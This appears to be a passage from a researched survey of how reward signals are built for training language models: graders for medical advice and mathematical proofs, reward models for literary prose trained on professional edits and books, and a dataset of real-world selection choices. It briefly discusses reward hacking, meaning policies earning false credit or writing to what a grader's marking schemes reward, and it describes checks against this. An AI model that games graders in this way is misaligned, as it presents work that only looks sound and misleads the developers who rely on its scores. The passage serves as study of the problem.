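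Such a rubric is also unlikely to reward something that all eight replies miss. If none of them notices that the man's chest hurts on the stairs, the combined answer will probably recommend an antacid, and the rubric will probably reward that advice. The researchers could check answers to mathematics problems, and there the combined answer was right despite all eight attempts being wrong on only about 1% of questions.

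An average score could easily hide such a failure. Suppose a policy learned from physicians' rubrics to recognise a hidden emergency in 5 of the 500 test conversations, and its score rose by 0.5 in each of those five. The average would rise by 5 × 0.5 / 500 = 0.005, which is too small to notice in a test of that size, even though the improvement might save the five patients' lives.

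## Mathematical proofs: marking schemes and automatic graders

People have formalised expert judgement further in mathematics than in any other field. A computer can check the final answer to many problems, and it can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. But most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary prose, and marking prose takes judgement, much as reviewing a chatbot's medical advice does.

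### Three ways to reward a solution

| Signal | What it can reward | What it can't reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matching final answer | The right number or expression | A sound argument, or any work on a problem with no short answer |
| Formally checked proof | An argument in which every step follows | Clarity, insight, importance, or a proof with one small gap |
| Marked prose proof | Sound reasoning and partial progress, and clarity if the marker looks for it | Correctness with certainty, because markers make mistakes |

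Checking whether a final answer matches the correct one is nearly a solved problem. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" and a pair of intervals in symbols. The model agreed with people on 98.9% of 800 solutions.

A right answer is weak evidence of a sound argument. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems collected from working mathematicians. Each asks for a proof, and many add follow-up questions with short answers. On the 40 problems that had both a marked proof and scored short answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.51. One problem asked for a closed formula, and Grok 4 got two marks out of three for a formula that still contained a long sum. Such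 a formula gives the same numbers as a closed one, so checking the numbers can't tell them apart. Wrong proofs often contained just one false claim, which the model might present as a "well-known result".

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks a formal proof step by step against the rules of logic. In 2026 proof assistants confirmed that several major proofs found by AI were correct. Mathematicians still have to judge whether people can follow these proofs, whether they contain an idea that is useful elsewhere, and whether the results were worth proving. For example, if one proof establishes a result only under a special assumption and a later proof removes that assumption, a proof assistant can confirm both but can't determine how much more the second result is worth.

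A formal reward also depends on the problem being stated correctly, since a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem would earn full credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) calls automatic translation from prose into formal language brittle, and aims instead to improve the marking of proofs written in prose.

### How far mathematicians agree

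In IMProofBench, each problem's author marks the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and answers eight yes-or-no questions about them. To test the marks, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians independently grade answers to 18 problems, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reaches the correct end result | 93.7% |
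| Understands the problem | 81.5% |
| Makes useful progress | 75.9% |
| Invents facts | 74.4% |
| Shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Contains faulty logic | 66.7% |
| Overall progress, exactly the same mark | 56.2% |

The 56.2% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, and the marks were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. HealthBench's doctors agreed 77.5% of the time on whether a reply met a criterion. Surprisingly, mathematicians agreed less often on whether a proof's logic was faulty. Two graders may have noticed the same flaw but recorded it differently, one as faulty logic and the other as a conceptual error. A second grader also sometimes rejected a proof because they didn't know that a result it cited was real. The problems' authors should make this mistake less often.

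Ma and colleagues found closer agreement on olympiad problems. Their experts marked proofs from 0 to 7 and were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, even though one point is a much stricter tolerance on this scale. The experts had a marking scheme for each problem and had practised together, and the problems were easier than research questions.

### QEDBench's scale and its seven graders

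Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, recruited 48 expert evaluators, all with at least some doctoral coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science. They spent more than 1,000 hours marking five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. Where possible, two experts marked each problem, and a third settled disagreements. They used a scale with six tiers:

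| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | One small error that doesn't affect the rest |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium one that spreads |
| 0.25 | Severe failures, such as a large early mistake that ruins the rest |
| 0 | No proof, or a completely wrong one |

The pass mark for a proof is 0.9, which separates proofs that leave something out from proofs that get something wrong, and it takes expertise to tell the two apart.

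Seven language models then marked the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts with 72.2%. But DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs the experts passed and passed 39.6% of those they failed. In 100 proofs, that is about 8 sound ones failed and 13 flawed ones passed, so about a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. Its pass rate was still close to the experts' because the two kinds of error largely cancel. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the strongest grader, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

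The graders were too lenient in some fields and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's 0.14 too low. A single correction for leniency would therefore make the scores in some fields less accurate. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models penalise proofs for leaving out routine steps in standard calculations, while experts accept these omissions.

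They also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts' scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts had marked by the original rubric, so a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly should have agreed with them less. The result suggests that the stricter rubric did little to change how GPT-5.2 Pro graded, but not that a better rubric would be useless.

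### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues found that having a marking scheme helps a grader a great deal compared with having none. They built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same term, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive terms, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct. The scheme also caps the total at 5 if the last step is flawed. The weighted sums in the medical rubrics had no such caps, so an answer with a dangerous dose could outscore one with a safe dose.

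When OpenAI's o3 marked proofs out of 7 given only the problem, its marks differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. When it also had a reference solution and the marking scheme, the difference fell to 0.96. Without the solution and scheme, its marks were too high, especially for bad proofs. It gave one proof 7 as "essentially correct", but with the solution and scheme it found a fatal flaw and gave the same proof 1.

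Their final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and combines the marks. It was more than a point too generous on 10.8% of proofs and more than a point too harsh on 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs it had badly misgraded. Some looked complete, with the sections and lemmas that the scheme led the grader to expect, but their central claim was false. In others, ProofGrader treated a false claim as true but unjustified, or gave credit for advanced techniques without checking that they applied.

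When ProofGrader was too harsh, it was for different reasons. Models often try one approach, abandon it and then write a valid proof. Experts marked only the final argument, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned attempt. It sometimes penalised one flaw twice, or treated a mislabelled point in a diagram as if it undermined everything after it.

Luong and colleagues also found that their grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. Marking schemes may contribute to this. In Ma and colleagues' project, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts who reviewed them noticed that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one contest problem that asked for a bound, the official human scheme gave credit for how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method, whereas the model's scheme could give the same student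 nothing.

One remedy is to write a separate marking scheme for each known route, as Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues did when they marked olympiad proofs for *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026). No scheme would cover a proof that takes a new route.

### Why experts depart from the scheme

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader and the experts use different schemes. They had Gemini write a second scheme for each problem, using the same instructions, and o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. They concluded that graders need the schemes the experts used, "although experts do not strictly follow them".

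Marking schemes are partly a matter of convention. Mathematics doesn't determine whether a step is worth one point or two, so a grader with a different scheme will give different marks even if it understands the proof perfectly. The validity of a step is not a matter of convention, and the experts used their own judgement to assess it. Their instructions were to treat the scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist. They had good reason to do so, since they considered only about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

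Language models differ in how well they grade when they are allowed to accept valid alternatives to the marking scheme. The strongest grader, o3, had an average error of 0.96 when its instructions allowed alternatives and 1.10 when they were strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with strict instructions, which reduced its error from 1.34 to 1.23. A weaker grader probably gives too much credit when it has to judge whether an unfamiliar step is equivalent to one in the scheme.

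QEDBench's experts, by contrast, seem to have been stricter than their rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof skipped a core derivation by citing an advanced theorem, and interpret this as rigour beyond what the rubric required. But some of these deductions may have followed the rubric, which reserves full marks for proofs that justify everything that isn't common knowledge.

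All these marks concern correctness. Ma and colleagues left out readability and elegance, though a mathematician choosing between two correct proofs may care about these qualities.

### QED-Nano: marks as a reward

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used such marks to train a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The grader had to be accurate but fast, because it would mark every attempt during training.

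They judged each grader by the relative scores it gave to attempts at the same problem. Suppose experts give three proofs 1, 3 and 5, and a lenient grader gives them 3, 5 and 7. Subtracting each marker's average turns both sets into −2, 0 and +2, so the grader's error is zero. This is the right test for GRPO, the training procedure they used, because GRPO also subtracts the average. Leniency therefore harms training only when it favours some kinds of proof over others.

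On 438 proofs that people had marked, GPT-OSS-20B was most accurate when given strict instructions to follow the marking scheme. Its average error was 1.21 points, compared with 1.36 to 1.57 for four other sets of instructions. A second test used proofs like those it would mark in training, with reference marks from Gemini 3 Pro rather than people. GPT-OSS-20B's error was 1.19, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 1.16. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B for its speed.

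The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, which is about 170 times its size. During reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B marked each attempt from 0 to 7 using a scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. The model learns from how far each mark is above or below the average for that problem, so it learns nothing when all 16 marks are the same. To make this less likely, the researchers left out problems that the original model usually solved or never solved.

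| Model | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the grader in training | 38.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

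Imitation produced nearly all the improvement on IMO-ProofBench, and reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes used in training and also marked both proof tests, so QED-Nano may partly have learned to write what earns marks under Gemini's schemes. That can't easily explain the 10-point gain on final answers, which is the best evidence that QED-Nano learned some mathematics from the marks. It also scored higher than its own grader on all three tests, though sometimes only slightly. A grader apparently doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the model it grades, presumably because the marking scheme supplies the key steps.

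One experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs to look for reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems and found one serious discrepancy, on a calculation-heavy proof that contained an algebraic error. The result is reassuring, but this check was much less thorough than the checks throughout training that exposed growing false credit in the medical experiments.

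### Why averaging marks helps

Qu and colleagues report using only one grader in training. A grader that marks the same proof five times might give it 2, 5, 3, 4 and 3. The average, 3.4, is usually closer to the right mark than any one attempt, because the random errors partly cancel. Errors that recur every time do not. For n marks,

expected squared error = recurring error + random error / n

Ma and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the random and recurring parts of the error. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 1.265 points for a single run of o3 and 1.169 for the average of five. Squaring these gives about 1.60 and 1.37, so the random part is about 0.29 and the recurring part about 1.31. Averaging unlimited runs would therefore reduce the error only to about 1.14 points (√1.31). If o3 gives credit to a tidy proof of a false claim every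 time, averaging will preserve the mistake. Combining different models should remove more of the error, but not the part they share, such as the leniency towards combinatorics that QEDBench found in several of them.

Averaging several marks is especially useful for picking the best of many proofs, because the highest mark often goes to a proof the grader overrated. ProofGrader picked one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 out of 7. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Picks from a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, because it couldn't rank the proofs it marked correct. In reinforcement learning, random errors already partly cancel over thousands of marks, and running a grader five times takes five times as much compute, so a single run of a fast grader can be a sensible choice.

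When one false pass would put a bad proof into the training data, developers can grade each proof several times and require a pass every time. Mahdavi and colleagues kept a worked solution as a training example only if a model accepted it every time they asked. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of flawed proofs. If a grader with that error rate made independent errors, requiring three passes out of three would let through about 5.5% of flawed proofs (0.38³). Real graders repeat many of their mistakes, so the actual figure would be higher.

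## Literary writing: what professional writers' edits and books teach a model

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a step in a proof follows from the one before, but writers have no such test for a paragraph of fiction, and few would trust a marking scheme for one. They can still rewrite a bad sentence, and the best of them have published books of good writing. Researchers have used both the edits and the books as training data.

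### Judging prose at close to chance

In 2025, leading language models could not grade prose well enough for a developer to rely on them to reward good writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. A judge picks the better-written text in each pair, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 51.7%. A Skywork reward model that scored 93% on a general benchmark scored 60.5% on this one. The table compares GPT-4o and the newer o3 with a reward model that the researchers trained on professional writers' edits.

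| Dataset | What the judge compares | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Long stories by people and AI | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and professionals' edits of them | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Celebrated authors and trained writers imitating them | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
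| LM Arena | AI answers, judged by the public | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o's errors were systematic, although its average was close to what guessing would produce. On Synthetic Mirror it chose the AI text more than 92% of the time, so reversing its choices there would have made it right more than 92% of the time. It also tended to prefer the drafts in LAMP to the versions that professionals had improved. A policy trained on its choices would have learned the habits that the professionals were cutting.

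Later tests showed the same weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 14 language models averaged 53.9% on another set of writing preferences, and that models with better reasoning did no better. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the labels came from 11 professional evaluators, who practised for eight hours and then scored texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The two texts in each pair had similar lengths and no factual or grammatical errors, so models could not choose between them on those grounds.

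In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on academic prose. They removed a section from a well-written paper, had a model write a replacement, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 choose between the two. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, they scored the model's version higher every time.

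### Turning edits into a reward

The edits came from LAMP, a collection the same three researchers had assembled for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). It contains 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each with a professional writer's edited version. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10.

Chakrabarty and colleagues turned each pair of a draft paragraph and its edited version into four training examples. Two show both paragraphs, once in each order, and the model has to pick the edited one. The other two show a single paragraph, and the model has to predict its score, for example 4 for the draft and 6 for the edited version. The 1,000 training pairs gave 4,000 examples. The best reward model was ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It beat versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion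 parameters.

The reward model's 74.3% average overstates how well it judges prose. The Synthetic Mirror dataset always counts the human text as better, so a commercial AI detector scored 100% on it without judging quality. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, which shrinks the reward model's lead from ten points to about four. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages, the two are level. The editors were paid to fix flaws in AI prose, and their edits seem to have taught the reward model mainly to recognise those flaws.

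The reward model is still useful for improving AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama, generated 20 edited versions of each, and discarded those that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit, without knowing which was which. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the highest-scoring edit rather than a random one.

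The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. A developer could reasonably rely on the model's preferences only when the difference in scores is large.

### What an edit adds to a comparison

In an invented example, a model writes, "The kitchen was silent, a heavy silence that spoke of everything they had lost. Maria folded his shirts." An editor cuts it to "The kitchen was silent. Maria folded his shirts." If a rater had instead preferred a different story to the draft, the reason could have been the silence, the shirts or the name Maria. The draft and the edited version differ only in the words the editor cut, so the preference must be about those words.

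An edit also shows where the fault is and how to fix it. The reward model did not use this information directly, because its training examples contained only whole paragraphs and scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the marked passages to train a separate model that finds weak phrases and replaces them with new wording. The reward model still picked up something about individual edits. When the researchers applied the professionals' edits to a draft one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the training data contained no partly edited paragraphs.

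Edits don't include the writer's reasons. An editor may delete a phrase because they think it is a cliché, or because they think it explains something the story already makes clear. Editing also starts from the draft's idea, so editing a dull story improves the prose but leaves the story dull. An edited version, like the preferred text in a comparison, may be better than the alternative without being good.

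### Trained writers against models

Books supply good prose that did not begin as a chatbot's draft. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested what a model could learn from books. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author, and each was paid $75 per passage of up to 450 words.

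Each prompt gave the writers 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same prompts.

The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained each copy to write its author's passages from the descriptions. They excluded the passage that everyone had to imitate from this training.

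The 28 writers also judged the passages, though never their own, as did 516 college-educated general readers. None of them knew which passages came from AI. Three writers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers for the 150 pairs with a prompted model and 21 for the 90 pairs with a fine-tuned model. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. That makes (150 × 22 + 90 × 24) × 2 = 10,920 judgements.

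Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

For style, the trained readers' odds ratio for fine-tuned models was 8.16. Its square root, about 2.86, gives the odds that they chose the AI passage over the human one, which means they chose it 74% of the time. The table converts all eight ratios the same way.

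| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' verdict on both questions. Their preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. It also rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

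### Counting readers and counting pairs

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a larger convergence between the two groups of readers. The writing task and the 28 trained readers were the same, but this analysis used 131 general readers, five per pair, and counted only the majority's choice for each pair. With prompted models, the majority of trained readers judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs, and the majority of general readers did so in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the figures were 37.8% and 31.1%, a gap of 6.7 points, or six pairs out of 90.

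In the study with 516 general readers, the gap between individual choices fell from about 31 points to about 12. One reason for the difference is that majority voting exaggerates a preference. If three readers each independently choose the human passage 73.5% of the time, their majority chooses it about 83% of the time. Real readers of the same pair don't choose independently, so the close match with 82.7% is partly luck.

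The papers also disagree about the gap that remained after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The larger study, which had about four times as many general readers per pair, did find a difference, and on quality it was unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have narrowed the gap by more than half without closing it.

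The prompted and fine-tuned results also cover different sets of authors, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled all readers and compared the two methods for the same 30 authors, the AI's share of choices was still higher with fine-tuning, by a median of 34 points on style and 13 on quality.

### What the books conveyed

The experiment compared giving a model instructions and 20 examples in a prompt with training it on about 583 times as much text. Because the prompt included examples as well as instructions, and the training used far more text, the result doesn't establish that the books taught the models something nobody could put into instructions.

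However, across the 30 authors, the researchers found almost no relationship between the amount of text and readers' preferences, though they had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. Perhaps two books are enough to convey a style. Or the main effect of training may have been to stop the model writing like a chatbot, in which case any good book would have done.

The trained readers' choices suggest that both happened. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of their choices by 31 points on quality and 45 on style, as we would expect if the models had also learned something about the particular author. Training a model on one author and having it imitate another would be a better test.

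Some of what good examples contain can be written down. Li and colleagues had a language model write criteria for judging a missing section of an academic paper, then checked whether the criteria scored the expert's original above a model's version. When they didn't, the researchers gave the failures to another model, which revised the instructions for writing criteria. On papers kept out of the training set, the experts' sections at first scored 4.2 points below the model's, but after several rounds of revision they scored 2.8 points above.

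The first criteria were checklists of the paper's content. They rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for what they had deliberately left out, much as the medical rubrics rewarded long answers. The later criteria rewarded careful selection and economy. Any academic editor could have suggested those qualities, so the first criteria failed partly because no one had written the right instructions.

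Criteria learned this way might only detect human authorship, as the AI detector did. Li and colleagues sorted the human papers by quality to check this. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and the worst-written by 0.37, so the criteria also measure something about quality.

The researchers applied the same method to fiction, using public-domain books by authors who included Pulitzer and Nobel winners. Training on the learned criteria raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the author's own continuation scores 10. In a small blind test, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's by 19 to 1. They are not professional novelists, and the test did not include the real authors' text, so the result shows only a large improvement over a weak starting point.

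Criteria still worked badly for some features of style. Li and colleagues found that model graders were unreliable at judging how closely a text matched human writing on measures such as variation in sentence length and rate of punctuation. A short program can compute these exactly, so they tried adding such a program to the reward. This kind of measurement can capture features of novelists' writing that few of them could describe, such as how much their sentence lengths vary.

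### Other explanations for the result

Fine-tuning removed many signs of AI writing. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompted models, trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with high detector scores, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Clichés therefore explain some of the readers' preference, but probably only a small part. Clichés and two other measured features together explained only about a quarter of the original effect.

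Fine-tuning can make a model's grammar worse, so the researchers had GPT-4o correct errors, awkward phrases and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. This was a sensible way to focus readers on style, but the human writers' passages might also have benefited from copy-editing.

Copying is a more serious possibility. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models on a very similar task, turning summaries of passages into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books held out of fine-tuning, apparently because they had memorised them in their original training. Fine-tuning on Murakami alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. About 40% of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o copied came from a part of the book other than the one summarised.

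Wholesale copying probably doesn't explain the readers' preferences. Liu and colleagues combined 100 attempts at each passage, whereas the reader study used one. Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked for overlap with the original passage, replaced the few outputs that copied from it, and reported little copying from the author's other books. Short borrowed phrases are harder to rule out. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested models on the same author, 90% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. A few such phrases could make a passage sound more like its author, which would affect the judgements of style most.

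The task favoured the models because a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot and the prompt specified what should happen. In the earlier work on edits, the descriptions in the prompts were often half to three-quarters as long as the passage. When Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu gave models only about 30 words of guidance, a version of their reward model gave the writing median scores of 4.8 to 6.6, compared with around 7 for the newest models with full descriptions. The reader study therefore tested how well models put a supplied scene into words, not whether they could invent one.

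The human writers were also imitating someone else. Imitation is a traditional way to learn to write, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that it takes compositional judgement, but the writers might have done better in their own voices. The fine-tuned models had also trained on complete works, while the writers received 20 extracts. Readers never compared the AI with the celebrated authors, because they might have recognised the originals. Readers often preferred a specially trained model's imitation to a talented young writer's, but this doesn't show that they would prefer a novel written by the model.

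### Whose taste should set the reward

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons readers gave and found that general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace was known for long sentences. Trained readers more often discussed the narrator's point of view, quoted particular images and objected to over-explanation.

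Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. When the AI passages came from prompted models, kappa on quality was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. General readers leaned towards AI prose overall but hardly agreed about which AI passages were better than the passages they were compared with. A reward model trained on their choices would probably learn the general preference for smooth prose and little else about these passages.

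Low agreement among general readers doesn't make their preferences wrong, since people enjoy different books. Their choices can also be predictable on other material. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that matched Reddit users' preferences between stories 78% of the time. The reward model trained on professional edits matched the public's choices in LM Arena only 51% of the time, so a developer who wants to please the public can't assume that it shares professionals' taste.

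As with the intensive-care doctors earlier, a pooled score would depend on the mix of judges. With prompted models, three trained readers and 19 general ones judged each pair. The AI passage wins about 53% of the vote if every reader counts equally, but only about 42% if the two groups count equally.

Keeping separate scores for the two groups would avoid this, and the developer could then choose which scores to use for each task. General readers can judge well whether a leaflet is clear. The case for using trained readers is stronger for literary fiction, because they noticed faults that most general readers did not mention and applied more consistent standards.

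But these 28 people had the same kind of education, and one of them compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American writing programmes. Even they may favour smooth prose when they judge short extracts. After learning which passages AI had written, one writer worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

Fine-tuning on books does not require readers' votes, but someone still has to choose the books. In this study, the doctoral students helped select the 50 authors, about two-thirds of whom had won major prizes. The models learned from writers whom critics and prize juries already admired.

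## Forty-two selection tasks: measuring what written criteria miss

Prize juries, editors and voters leave a record of what they chose, but seldom why. If written criteria fully captured their judgement, a grader applying those criteria would predict the choices as well as a model trained on thousands of them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in seven fields and used the difference in accuracy to estimate what the criteria miss.

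### Choices people made anyway

Their dataset, CreativePreferences, covers coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. It combines 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements. About 16 million of these are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as like counts. Because nobody made the judgements for a study, people are less likely to have given opinions they don't hold, a risk Ghafouri and colleagues saw with paid raters.

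The judgements come from three sources:

- Gatekeepers accept or reject each text, as when a programmer decides whether to merge a proposed change into a project's code.
- Expert curators, such as editors and prize juries, pick a few winners from a large pool.
- Communities react in large numbers, and their reactions add up to a score, such as a joke's upvotes or a paper's citations.

Each of the dataset's 42 prediction tasks is to tell the chosen texts from the rest. The comparisons between fields use the 28 tasks for which the researchers had a full set of predictors.

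### Three predictors

The program predictor uses only short computer programs. One checks whether a code change makes a failing test pass, and another analyzes how a story's paragraphs are arranged.

The criteria predictor adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for fiction and "every inference warranted, no jumps" for mathematics. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, marks each text 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable on each criterion. A statistical model then learns from past choices how much each mark should count, whereas MYCIN's doctors had to guess the weights.

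The trained predictor is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. It is effectively a reward model. In one version, the input also included the marks for the written criteria.

Spangher and colleagues call the criteria predictor's lead over the program predictor the verifiability gap. It reflects preferences that people can state but a program can't check. They call the trained predictor's lead over the criteria predictor the articulability gap, which reflects preferences that a model can learn from examples but that the criteria don't capture.

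### From AUC to a share

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a predictor scores a random chosen text higher than a random unchosen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Suppose a predictor scores two accepted papers 0.9 and 0.4, and two rejected ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one, and the predictor scores the accepted paper higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75.

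To compare tasks, they calculated how much of the trained predictor's advantage over guessing the criteria predictor also achieved:

share = (AUC of criteria predictor − 0.5) / (AUC of trained predictor − 0.5)

One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. The criteria predictor scored 0.665 and the trained predictor 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292 ≈ 57%. This is a share of what the trained predictor could predict, and much of what decided the votes was beyond all three predictors.

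The table gives the AUC of each predictor on nine tasks and the share that the criteria captured.

| Choice to predict | Programs | With criteria | Trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Papers picked for a conference spotlight or talk | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Code changes merged on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
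| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| The BBC's most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |

The researchers put the share for whole fields at 85% or more in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and at 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and academia. The share for a single task can fall well outside its field's range.

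### Jokes, proofs and moderators

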